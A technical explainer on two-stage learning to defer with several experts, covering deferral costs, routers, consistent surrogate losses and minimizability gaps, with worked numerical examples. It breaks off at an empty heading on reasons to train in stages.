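# Two-stage learning to defer with several experts

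## Predicting, deferring and training in two stages

Learning to defer is the area of machine learning that studies systems that, for each input, either answer with their own model or pass the input to an expert. The expert may be a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator, or another model, typically a larger and more expensive one. Developers fit the deferral rule to past cases for which they have both the true answer and the experts' answers. In the two-stage version with several experts, they first train the answering model, then freeze it and train a second model to choose whether the first model or one of the experts should answer.

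Suppose the system's own model errs on some kind of case with probability 0.30. Expert 1 errs with probability 0.20 and charges 0.05 per question, and expert 2 errs with probability 0.10 and charges 0.25. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss plus the fee is 0.30 for the model, 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 for expert 1 and 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 for expert 2. Expert 1 should therefore answer, even though expert 2 is the most accurate. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that a query beats the internal prediction when the expected drop in loss exceeds the fee. Expert 1 meets this condition because it lowers the expected loss by 0.10 for a fee of 0.05. Expert 2 does not, because it lowers the expected loss by 0.20 for a fee of 0.25. Expert 2 would become the best choice if its fee fell below 0.15.

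### Agents, costs and the deferral loss

The model that answers when the system does not defer is the base predictor, written *h*. The predictor and the experts *g*₁, …, *g*_J together are the agents, and the predictor has the number 0. On a case with input *x* and true answer *y*, each agent has a cost:

$$c_0(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}, \qquad c_j(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{g_j(x)\neq y\} + \beta_j \quad (j = 1,\dots,J).$$

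The indicator **1**{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and β_j is the fee for consulting expert *j*. Mao, Mohri and colleagues posed the two-stage problem with costs of this kind in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023). They also multiplied the expert's error by a weight, so setting the weight to zero leaves only the fee.

The router is the function that picks an agent. It computes a score *r*(*x*, *j*) for every agent and selects the highest, with some fixed rule for ties; *r*(*x*) denotes the agent selected. The deferral loss is the cost of that agent:

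$$L_{\text{def}}(r,x,y) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} c_j(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=j\}.$$

Exactly one indicator in the sum equals 1, so the sum is the cost of whichever predictor or expert answered. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) uses the same sum but counts the predictor as one of the experts and starts numbering at 1. "Two experts" can therefore mean two outside parties or one outside party plus the predictor, depending on the paper.

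The 0.25 in the example above was an average. On any single case expert 1 costs either 0.05 or 1.05, depending on whether the answer is right, and the router has to choose before anyone knows which. It has the input and nothing else. The best possible router therefore picks, at each *x*, the agent with the lowest expected cost given that input:

$$r^*(x) = \arg\min_j \; \mathbb{E}\left[c_j(x,Y)\mid X=x\right].$$

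Fees and errors are measured on the same scale, so setting a fee of 0.05 means judging twenty consultations to be as bad as one mistake. The fee is rarely an actual price. Mao and colleagues say that developers typically choose the cost function by cross-validation, trying values on held-out data, and they list the lack of a principled method for choosing it as a limitation of their work.

In the paper's experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, most of the accuracy gained by adding experts depended on the choice of fees. The base predictor alone classified 70.56% of images correctly. With three larger networks available as experts, accuracy rose to 77.68% when they charged no fee, but only to 72.42% with fees of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34. This does not mean the second router is worse, because accuracy doesn't account for the fees, and a router trained with fees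 should defer less.

### From refusing to deferring

Deferral grew out of abstention, in which a classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. C. K. Chow worked out the optimal rule for abstaining in 1957 and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which relates the error rate to the abstention rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for a penalty *c*, which is to abstain when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.25 the threshold is 0.75, so a model that assigns its most likely class a probability of 0.7 should abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also covers losses other than plain error. In that setting, the classifier abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the penalty, and either choice is optimal when the two are equal.

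Chow's rule needs only the classifier's confidence. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, argued that confidence is often the wrong guide when the classifier comes from a restricted family, and proposed learning a separate rejection function alongside it. In their one-dimensional example, the best available predictor labels every *x* above a threshold θ positive. Its confidence is the distance from θ, so a confidence rule can reject only a band centred on θ. If the region worth rejecting is everything below another point η, no such band matches it, but a separate function *r*(*x*) = *x* − η does. Two-stage deferral keeps this separation by using a router distinct from the predictor. Cortes and colleagues trained their two functions together, but they mention earlier work on learning under budget constraints that fixed a classifier and then learned the rejection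 function, so this order of training predates the phrase "learning to defer".

In all of these methods, the penalty for refusing a case is the same whoever handles it next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced this fixed penalty with the actual loss of the downstream decision-maker, and called the result learning to defer. They also proved that abstention is a special case. If the expert's loss is a constant α on every example, then the loss from deferring is always α plus the fee, which is equivalent to a fixed refusal penalty. If expert 1 erred with probability 0.20 on every kind of case, the best router would make the same decisions as it would under a refusal penalty of 0.25.

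Abstaining and deferring can require different decisions when skill varies. Suppose that on a group of cases the predictor errs with probability 0.30 and expert 1 with probability 0.40. A system that assigns abstention a cost of 0.25 hands these cases over, but the real cost is 0.45, so it should have kept them. Madras and colleagues give a medical example. A model that is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They add that, by the same logic, a model should defer less readily on cases from a group that the human decision-maker treats unfairly.

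However, minimising their training loss need not lead to the best deferral rule, even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, introduced the first loss that does lead to the best rule for problems with more than two classes. They treated "defer" as one more class, which adds a single output to an ordinary classifier. With one expert and no fee, the resulting rule is to defer when the expert's probability of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label. Chow's rule has the same form, but with the constant 1 − *c* in place of the expert's accuracy at *x*.

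Mozannar and Sontag considered one expert and trained everything at once. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), Mao, Mohri and Zhong credit Verma and colleagues with the first consistent losses for several experts, published earlier that year, and extend them to more general costs. The two-stage paper by Mao, Mohri and colleagues also appeared in 2023. In older work, Madras and colleagues use "two-stage framework" to describe the flow of a decision, first the model and then the human, rather than the order of training.

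Deferral also differs from averaging several answers or taking a vote. A committee has to consult all its members, whereas a router consults at most one expert per case and, in the standard setting, uses that expert's answer unchanged. In the opening example, the two fees add up to 0.30, so a committee of all three agents would cost more than expert 1's 0.25 even if it never made a mistake. Madras and colleagues compare deferral to a mixture of experts, an architecture in which a trainable gate chooses among trainable sub-models. In deferral, however, developers have no control over the human or outside model that the gate can choose. Two-stage training goes further, because the gate is the only part still being trained in the second stage.

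### The procedure, step by step

1. **Obtain the predictor.** Developers train *h* with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, or take a model that already exists.
2. **Freeze it.** Its parameters do not change again.
3. **Record the costs.** On each labelled case they run *h*, collect every expert's answer, compare all the answers with the label and add the fees. Each case yields a row of *J* + 1 numbers.
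4. **Fit the router.** They choose a function from inputs to agents that makes the recorded cost of the chosen agents low on average.
5. **Run it.** For a new input the router computes its scores, the agent with the highest score answers, and the operator pays that agent's fee and no other.

Step 3 turns a mixed crowd of people and models into a table. With the fees from the opening example, three invented cases might produce these rows:

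| Labelled case | Predictor | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone is right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B: only the predictor is wrong | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C: only expert 2 is right | 1 | 1.05 | 0.25 |

The average cost is 0.67 if the predictor answers all three cases, 0.38 if expert 1 does, and 0.25 if expert 2 does. Sending A to the predictor, B to expert 1 and C to expert 2 lowers the average to 0.10. A router has no access to the table at run time, so it can achieve this average only if its class of functions can distinguish the three inputs.

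The cases in step 3 should be ones that the predictor did not train on. A large network can fit its training set almost perfectly, so its recorded loss there would be close to zero and the router would learn never to defer. A doctor may also answer the same question differently on another day, so Mozannar and Sontag treat the expert's answer as a random draw that depends on the input and the label. Their training data are triples of input, label and expert's answer, and the expert may have used information that the model never receives, such as a conversation with the patient. With several experts, each training example includes an answer from each expert.

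At the fees above, collecting both experts' answers on 10,000 labelled cases is equivalent to making 3,000 mistakes. Letting expert 1 answer all those cases would be equivalent to 2,500, including both its fees and its errors. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that collecting every expert's answers for training undermines the purpose of deferral, which is to consult experts sparingly.

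Their remedy is to ask at most one expert per training case. The algorithm keeps a pool of routers that still look plausible. It picks an expert at random, then queries that expert with a probability that depends on how much the routers disagree about the expert on this case. Each answer it obtains is weighted by one over the probability of having obtained it, which keeps the estimated loss correct on average. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of full recording with fewer than 40% of the expert queries. Madras and colleagues suggest that developers working with human experts could instead pool decisions from many people, perhaps through crowdsourcing, on the theory that human decision-makers share common tendencies. Pooling would presumably work less well when the experts' individual strengths are the reason for having several of them.

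Freezing the predictor avoids retraining it but doesn't reduce the cost of expert answers. Mao, Mohri and colleagues had large language models in mind, where retraining together with a deferral function "could take several weeks or months". Joint training is impossible for a closed model that developers can reach only through a paid interface, because they cannot change its parameters. The two-stage procedure needs only the model's answers. It also makes later changes easier. When a hospital replaces one of its specialists, the developers need the new specialist's answers on the labelled cases and must refit the router, but they can leave the predictor unchanged.

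Freezing the predictor can reduce accuracy because it cannot then specialise in the cases that are not deferred to experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) derives the size of this reduction but does not conclude that two-stage training is necessarily inferior.

### Training the router without a usable gradient

In step 4, the natural objective is the average deferral loss over the table, but gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Gradient descent changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and such small changes generally leave the deferral loss the same.

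In case B, if the router's scores are 1.0 for the predictor, 0.9 for expert 1 and 0.2 for expert 2, the router chooses the predictor and the loss is 1. If a training step raises expert 1's score to 0.99, the router still chooses the predictor and the loss is still 1. Once that score passes 1.0, the loss drops to 0.05. The slope is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump itself, so gradient descent cannot use this loss to train the router. Ordinary classification error has the same problem. Searching directly for the best router is computationally intractable for most families of functions.

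The way around this is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that developers minimise in place of the deferral loss. Surrogates differ by task, and a router for numerical predictions needs a different one from a router for classes. For classification, DeSalvo and colleagues use a form that goes back to the 2023 two-stage paper:

$$L(r,x,y) = -\sum_{j=0}^{J} \left(1-c_j(x,y)\right)\log p_j(x), \qquad p_j(x) = \frac{e^{r(x,j)}}{\sum_{k} e^{r(x,k)}}.$$

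The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. An agent that is cheap on a case gets a large weight, and the loss falls as that agent's share grows. On case B the weights are 0, 0.95 and 0.75. Raising expert 1's score from 0.9 to 0.99 now lowers the loss from about 2.15 to 2.13. The change is small, but it is a slope, and gradient descent can follow it all the way past the point where expert 1 overtakes the predictor. (On case C, expert 1's cost of 1.05 would give a negative weight. Dividing every cost by 1.25, the largest value possible here, removes the problem without altering which agent is cheapest.)

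A smooth loss is easy to invent, and many smooth losses would train a router to do the wrong thing. Bayes-consistency is the property that rules this out in the limit. Write $\mathcal{E}_L(r)$ for the expected surrogate loss of a router, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(r)$ for its expected deferral loss, and add a star for the lowest value that any function at all can reach. The surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, for every sequence of routers $r_1, r_2, \dots$,

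$$\mathcal{E}_L(r_n) - \mathcal{E}_L^* \to 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(r_n) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}^* \to 0.$$

The opening example shows why the loss above qualifies. The expected costs there were 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35, so the average weights are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.65. Setting the derivatives of the expected surrogate to zero gives shares proportional to those weights, which are 0.333, 0.357 and 0.310. Expert 1, which has the lowest expected cost, gets the largest share and therefore the case. The same happens for any costs between 0 and 1, because the agent with the lowest expected cost always has the largest average weight. But Expert 1's share is only 0.024 larger than the predictor's, and a router fitted to a modest sample could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

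Researchers disagree somewhat about how much Bayes-consistency matters, and even one group's papers differ. In the two-stage paper, Mao, Mohri and colleagues write that it "is not relevant in learning tasks", because no real training procedure searches over all functions. Two years later, in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao and colleagues call it necessary and fundamental. The later view seems more accurate. A router trained with a surrogate that lacks Bayes-consistency can send cases to the wrong agent however much data and computing power the developers have, which is a good reason to discard the surrogate. Having the property is a weaker reason to choose a surrogate. The definition gives no rate, so a router whose surrogate loss is merely close to the minimum may still have a poor deferral loss. It also compares routers with the best of all functions, although the developers may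 be fitting a linear model.

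## The lowest achievable cost when the predictor comes from a limited class

Developers choose the base predictor from a limited set of functions, the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain size. A weak class limits how low the whole system's cost can go, even with a perfect router. Papers on deferral measure this limit in three ways, which their notation makes easy to confuse.

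### An example with two inputs

Suppose that only two inputs occur, A and B, equally often. The true answer is 1 with probability 0.9 at A and 0.2 at B, and is otherwise 0. The class contains just two predictors, "always 1" and "always 0". Real classes are much larger, but many share the defect of this one, which is that no single member does well everywhere. There are two experts and neither charges a fee, so every expected cost is a probability of error:

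| Agent | At A | At B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always 1" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| "Always 0" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Expert 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An ordinary first stage minimises the predictor's own error and ignores the experts, so it selects "always 1". The best router for this predictor leaves A to the predictor, whose 0.10 is slightly lower than expert 1's 0.12, and sends B to expert 2. The system's cost is then (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25.

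If the developers freeze "always 0" instead, the best router sends A to expert 1 and leaves B to the predictor, so the system's cost is (0.12 + 0.20)/2 = 0.16. The less accurate predictor gives the better system because it does well at B, where both experts are poor. "Always 1" does well at A, but expert 1 is nearly as good there.

Choosing the best predictor separately for each input gives a lower average cost. "Always 1" costs 0.10 at A and "always 0" costs 0.20 at B, and no expert costs less at either input, so the average is 0.15. No system with a single predictor from this class can reach 0.15, because that predictor would have to answer 1 at A and 0 at B.

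### Three benchmarks

Let $\bar c_0(h,x)$ be the expected cost of predictor $h$ at input $x$, let $\bar c_j(x)$ be that of expert $j$ with any fee included, and let $m(x)$ be the lowest expert cost at $x$. If the router can be any function, the three figures are

$$B_{\text{frozen}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{\bar c_0(h,X),\, m(X)\}\right],$$

$$B_{\text{pair}} = \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{\bar c_0(h,X),\, m(X)\}\right],$$

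$$B_{\text{point}} = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\left\{\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\bar c_0(h,X),\, m(X)\right\}\right].$$

The infimum, written inf, is the lowest cost, or the value the costs approach if there is no lowest one. $B_{\text{frozen}}(h)$ is the lowest cost with a given predictor $h$, which is 0.25 for "always 1" and 0.16 for "always 0". $B_{\text{pair}}$ is the lowest cost over all pairs of a predictor from the class and a router, which is 0.16. $B_{\text{point}}$, the pointwise figure, is 0.15.

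The formulas for $B_{\text{pair}}$ and $B_{\text{point}}$ differ only in that $B_{\text{pair}}$ takes the infimum outside the average and $B_{\text{point}}$ takes it inside. An average of infima is never greater than the infimum of the average, so $B_{\text{point}} \le B_{\text{pair}} \le B_{\text{frozen}}(h)$ for every $h$ in the class.

Papers write all three as a starred or superscripted $\mathcal{E}$, or as a term inside a longer expression. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) take the infimum over routers only, which gives the frozen benchmark for two-stage training. Mao and colleagues (2023), in their two-stage paper, take it over predictors and routers together, although the predictor no longer changes in the second stage. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, use the frozen benchmark in one theorem and the best pair in another. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues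 (2025), in *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*, mark the best pair with a superscript B for "Bayes", which normally means the best over all functions.

A similar choice arises in online deferral, where cases arrive one at a time. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil and colleagues measure regret against the best single router in hindsight, with the infimum outside the sum over cases. They also define regret against an oracle that takes the best available action in each round. A system can match the best router in its class and still do worse than this oracle.

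The frozen benchmark is the practical one for a team that can't change its model. If their system is built on "always 1" and has a cost of 0.25, changing the router can't lower it. Changing the predictor as well could lower it to 0.16, the cost of the best pair. The pointwise figure is mostly useful in proofs, where one can treat each input separately and take the average at the end.

### The minimizability gap

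The minimizability gap is the best-pair cost minus the pointwise figure:

$$M = B_{\text{pair}} - B_{\text{point}}.$$

In the example it is 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01. The definition applies to any loss, including the surrogate losses used in training. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) gives the general version, the best expected loss within a class minus the average of the lowest losses at each input. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) writes it out for predictor and router together, with both infima inside the average. (The formula printed in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* omits the inner infimum, presumably by mistake, since the result would otherwise depend on which predictor and router one plugs in.)

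The gap is zero when a single member of the class does as well as the best member for each input, at almost every input. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves conditions of this kind for ordinary binary classification, and the same reasoning applies to deferral. In the example, the system built on "always 0" matches the pointwise figure at B and exceeds it by 0.02 at A, so the gap is half of that, 0.01.

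The gap depends on the experts as well as on the class, because experts with low cost on the inputs where the class does poorly can hide its weakness. If expert 1's fee were 0.18, its cost at A would be 0.30, and the best system would cost 0.25 with either predictor. The pointwise figure would still be 0.15, so the gap would grow from 0.01 to 0.10. Without any experts, the gap would be 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

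A class can have a small gap and still be poor. If the developers remove "always 0", only one predictor remains, so the best pair's cost and the pointwise figure are both 0.25 and the gap is zero. But the best achievable cost has risen from 0.16 to 0.25.

The approximation error, which is the best cost within the class minus the best cost over all functions, does measure this loss. An unrestricted predictor would answer 1 at A and 0 at B, for a cost of 0.15. The approximation error is therefore 0.01 with both constants in the class and 0.10 with "always 1" alone. *Linear-Core Surrogates* and *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* both describe the minimizability gap as at most the approximation error and generally finer. Whether it is finer depends on whether restricting the class changes the pointwise figure.

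### When a limited class changes the pointwise figure

The class contains only two constant predictors, yet its pointwise figure equals the best cost over all functions. This is because the formula takes the infimum separately at each point, and the infimum is reached by "always 1" at A and by "always 0" at B.

For classification error, the lowest cost at an input depends only on which labels the class can output there. Mao and colleagues state this as a lemma in the 2023 paper. If $\mathcal{H}(x)$ is the set of labels that members of the class give to $x$, then

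$$\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} P(h(x)\neq Y \mid X=x) = 1 - \max_{y\in\mathcal{H}(x)} P(Y=y\mid X=x).$$

A linear classifier with an adjustable intercept can assign either label to any single point, even if it can't separate the whole data set. So can the usual neural networks. For such classes, the lowest achievable loss at each point is the same as for all functions, so the gap in the deferral loss equals the approximation error. The claim that the gap is finer therefore does not apply to the deferral loss, which is the one developers care about.

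The pointwise figure does change if the classifier cannot output one of the labels. Suppose an old diagnostic model has no output for a recently described disease, and a patient has that disease with probability 0.7, a second disease with probability 0.2 and a third with probability 0.1. The best unrestricted classifier errs on this patient with probability 0.3. The best classifier in the old model's class predicts the second disease and errs with probability 0.8. More training data would not reduce this error, because no classifier in that class can output the missing label.

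Whether the missing label raises the system's pointwise cost depends on the experts. If a specialist errs on this patient with probability 0.25, the lowest cost is 0.25 for either class of model. If the specialist errs with probability 0.50, the missing label raises the lowest cost from 0.30 to 0.50.

Surrogate losses behave differently because they depend on the scores themselves, not only on which label scores highest. Consider the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−score)) on a positive example, and a class whose scores must lie between −1 and 1. The lowest loss this class can reach on a positive example is log(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.313, whereas unrestricted scores can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that every input has a certain label, and that one member of the class gives a score of 1 to all positives and −1 to all negatives. This member attains the lowest available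 loss at every input, so the gap is zero while the approximation error is about 0.313, which makes the gap the finer measure here. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves that, when labels are certain, the gap is zero if and only if the best function in the class attains the lowest available loss on almost all positives and almost all negatives.

For deferral, Mao and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that the gap may remain even for a "realizable" distribution, meaning one where some member of the class has zero deferral loss. The deferral loss is never negative, so if its best-pair value is zero, its pointwise value is also zero and it has no gap. The gap that remains must therefore be the surrogate's. Because of it, training can miss a perfect solution in its class even though a consistency bound holds.

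The router usually comes from a limited class as well, which can widen the gap without changing the pointwise figure. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* calls a router class regular if, for each input and each agent, some router in the class selects that agent. This requirement is weak, since three constant routers, one for the predictor and one for each expert, satisfy it. With only these three, the lowest achievable cost in the example is 0.31, from sending every input to expert 1. The pointwise figure is still 0.15, so the gap is now 0.16, of which 0.15 comes from the router class and 0.01 from the predictor class.

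The same paper also uses a gap for routers alone when the predictor is frozen. With "always 1" frozen, the best constant router has a cost of 0.31 and the best router of any kind has a cost of 0.25, so this gap is 0.06. Both quantities are called the "minimizability gap", and their notation differs only in the arguments in parentheses.

### The deferral rule for a frozen predictor

Montreuil and colleagues give the optimal deferral rule as Lemma 4.2 of their multi-task paper. The model there produces a class and a number together, but the rule has the same form for any bounded cost. They write *g* and $\mathcal{G}$ for the predictor and its class. With *h* and $\mathcal{H}$ in their place, the lemma is

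$$r^B(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \bar c_0(h,x) \le \min_{j\ge 1}\bar c_j(x),\\ \text{the cheapest expert at } x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proof minimises the expected cost at each input over predictors and routers together. The lemma correctly describes how to reach this pointwise minimum. But in the paper's two-stage setting, the predictor has already been trained, and the left side of the inequality uses the best cost that any predictor in the class could achieve at $x$, not the trained predictor's cost.

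Suppose a developer froze "always 1" and applied the rule literally. At A the infimum is 0.10 and the lowest expert cost is 0.12, so the rule keeps the case. At B the infimum is 0.20, achieved by "always 0", and the lowest expert cost is 0.40, so the rule keeps this case too and never defers. But the frozen predictor, "always 1", answers at B and errs there with probability 0.80, which brings the system's cost to 0.45. This is no better than having no experts, and 0.20 worse than the best router for the same predictor.

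The correct rule for a frozen predictor is the best router $r^*$ from the previous section, which uses that predictor's own expected cost $\bar c_0(h,x)$ in place of the infimum. For "always 1", it compares 0.10 with 0.12 at A and 0.80 with 0.40 at B, so it defers only at B and its expected cost is 0.25. The two rules agree if the frozen predictor is the best in its class at every input. They also agree if the lemma's class is taken to contain only the frozen predictor, which is probably the most charitable reading.

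Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, had already proved the version with the predictor's own cost, for one human expert and any fixed model. They also allow a cap on the share of cases that the human can take. The best policy defers a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold, which is zero without a cap and can rise when the cap binds. The human then takes the cases where this difference is largest.

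In the same paper, Okati and colleagues prove that, for squared error, replacing the expert's varying predictions with their average gives a biased estimate of the system's loss. Experts disagree with one another, so the expert's side of the comparison should use the expected loss of the answer the system will actually receive. Classification has an analogous problem. If each doctor in a large pool is right with probability 0.6 on some case, a majority vote might almost always be right, but a router that sends the case to one doctor has an expected error of 0.4.

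The infimum in Lemma 4.2 does not seem to have harmed the training method in the multi-task paper. In the sentence after the lemma, Montreuil and colleagues say that the router should use the model whenever "its expected cost is lower than that of any expert", which is the correct rule for a frozen predictor. Their algorithm also runs the trained model on each case and records the cost of its output, so the router learns about the frozen predictor rather than the best alternative in its class.

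The same holds for the logarithmic surrogate from the two-stage classification work, whose ideal router picks the agent with the lowest expected cost. With the predictor frozen at "always 1", that router leaves A with the predictor and sends B to expert 2. Its choice at B contradicts Lemma 4.2 as written. The mistake would matter to someone who estimated costs separately and coded the lemma by hand, or who used the lemma to judge whether a trained router was deferring too often.

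### Separating the predictor's share of the excess from the router's

Suppose that a finished system with predictor $h$ and router $r$ has expected deferral loss $\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r)$. Its excess over the pointwise figure splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r) - B_{\text{point}} = \underbrace{\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r) - B_{\text{frozen}}(h)}_{\text{router's regret}} + \underbrace{B_{\text{frozen}}(h) - B_{\text{point}}}_{\text{due to the predictor}}.$$

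The router's regret is what the developers could still save by improving the router while leaving the predictor alone. The remaining part would persist with a perfect router. It has a simple upper bound, which one can derive at a single input. Let $a$ be the frozen predictor's expected cost there, $a^*$ the lowest cost of any predictor in the class, and $m$ the cost of the cheapest expert. A perfect router pays $\min\{a,m\}$, and the pointwise figure is $\min\{a^*,m\}$. There are three cases:

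- If $m \ge a$, the router keeps the case and the difference is $a - a^*$.
- If $a^* \le m < a$, the router defers and the difference is $m - a^*$, which is less than $a - a^*$.
- If $m < a^*$, an expert is cheaper than any predictor in the class and the difference is zero.

So the difference is never more than $a - a^*$. Averaging over inputs gives the two-term bound:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r) - B_{\text{point}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X\left[\bar c_0(h,X) - \inf_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bar c_0(h',X)\right]}_{\text{predictor's own pointwise excess}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r) - B_{\text{frozen}}(h)}_{\text{router's regret}}.$$

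Mao and colleagues use this split in the appendix of the 2023 paper, and Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues use the same inequality between minima in theirs. Both groups then bound the router's regret by its excess surrogate loss, which training reduces.

For "always 1" with its best router, the regret is zero. At A the predictor is the best in its class, so it adds nothing to either side of the inequality. At B the actual difference is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, while the bound allows 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The averages over A and B are 0.10 and 0.30, so the inequality holds with a lot of room. The gap arises because expert 2 answers at B in place of the predictor, which lowers the actual cost, but the bound still counts the predictor's full error there.

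This looseness can put predictors in the wrong order, as the figures for both constants show when each has its best router:

| Frozen predictor | Bound on the excess | Excess over the pointwise figure | Excess over the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always 1" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "Always 0" | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 |

A developer who chose the predictor with the smaller bound would choose "always 1" and get the worse system. In general, the predictor's term in the bound is its average error minus a constant that is the same for the whole class. Minimising this term therefore means choosing the most accurate predictor, which the first stage already does.

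The published theorems look more complicated because they measure excess relative to the best pair. Their left side is the excess over the best pair plus the minimizability gap of the deferral loss. In the example this is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, which equals the excess over the pointwise figure. The predictor's term is its excess over the most accurate member of the class plus the minimizability gap of its own error. For "always 1" the excess is zero, because it is the most accurate member, and the gap is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. The predictor's term is therefore 0.30, and further first-stage training cannot reduce it.

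The papers' interpretation of their results makes this easy to miss. Mao and colleagues explain in the regression paper that if the first stage comes within ε₁ of the best in its class and the second-stage surrogate within ε₂, the excess deferral loss is at most ε₁ plus a function of ε₂ that goes to zero with it. They state that this requires the minimizability gaps to be zero. In the example, the system's deferral loss is 0.09 above that of the best pair even when ε₁ and the router's regret are both zero. The condition fails because the lowest error in the class is 0.45, while the lowest error of any function is 0.15.

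Montreuil and colleagues go further in the multi-task paper. To derive Bayes-consistency, they argue that it is reasonable to assume the model's excess cost vanishes relative to all functions, because the model was trained offline. This seems too generous, since completing the training doesn't guarantee that the class was rich enough. The assumption may be close to true for a large pretrained network on a familiar task. It's harder to defend for a deliberately small model that hands difficult cases to larger ones, which is one of the main uses of deferral.

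The loss of 0.09 comes from the order of training, because the first stage ranks predictors by their error on all cases, including those that an expert will later take. Okati and colleagues prove a related result for models with continuously adjustable parameters, namely that the best stand-alone model is suboptimal under deferral whenever the average gradient of its loss over the deferred cases is not zero. The gradients over all cases cancel at the stand-alone optimum, so if they don't cancel over the deferred cases, they don't cancel over the remaining cases either, and changing the parameters could reduce the loss on the cases that the model keeps.

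The example shows that a predictor can also be wrong for the system without any such pull. The router leaves the predictor only A, and "always 1" is already the best predictor there. Retraining it on A and refitting the router would change neither, so the system would stay at 0.25. To reach 0.16, the developers would have to change the predictor and the router at the same time. Joint training can in principle do this, and *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) confirms that training in stages carries no general guarantee of reaching the joint optimum.

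The best predictor also depends on the experts' fees. If expert 1 charges more than 0.18, "always 1" becomes the better choice, so the ordinary first stage's choice is correct, but only by luck. A team that freezes its predictor before it knows which experts it will have or what they will charge cannot tell which case will apply.

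## Training the predictor first or training both parts together

In the example with inputs A and B, ordinary first-stage training left the system's cost 0.09 above that of the best pair of predictor and router. Joint training fits the two together to avoid such gaps, but developers then need the experts' answers before the predictor is finished.

### The argument for joint training

The argument has four premises:

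1. No member of the predictor's class is best on every input, so fewer errors on some cases mean more errors on others.
2. Each expert does better on some kinds of case than on others, and the input shows which kind a case is.
3. The predictor's errors cost the system nothing on cases that an expert answers.
4. Ordinary training gives every case equal weight and ignores the experts' answers.

If all four hold, an ordinary first stage may use the predictor's limited capacity on cases that an expert would handle well, and neglect cases that the experts handle badly. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) proposed end-to-end training that concentrates the model on problems that are hard for people. Their human-machine teams did better than either the people or the machines alone in scientific discovery and medical diagnosis. This doesn't show that end-to-end training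 is better than training in stages, because a system trained in stages can also do better than either alone.

The premises open to dispute are that the class is limited and that the experts' strengths are predictable.

A rich enough class removes the conflict. Suppose the first stage finds a predictor $\hat h$ that is at least as good as every other member of the class at every input, and let $\hat r$ be the best router for it. Then for any other pair $(h, r)$,

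$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r) \;\ge\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(\hat h,r) \;\ge\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(\hat h,\hat r).$$

Replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ can't raise the system's loss on any case it doesn't defer, and replacing $r$ with $\hat r$ can't raise the total loss. Joint training therefore can't achieve a lower total loss, whoever the experts are. Deferral may still be worthwhile because, as Mozannar and Sontag point out, an expert may have information that the model lacks.

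*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies deferral from one trained model to a second. If the second model's performance is hard to predict from the input, a learned deferral rule may only check the first model's confidence. A joint method then can't identify where the expert is weak and train the predictor for those cases. It could still train the predictor to concentrate on easier cases and give up on those that are hard for it.

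### Reasons to train in stages

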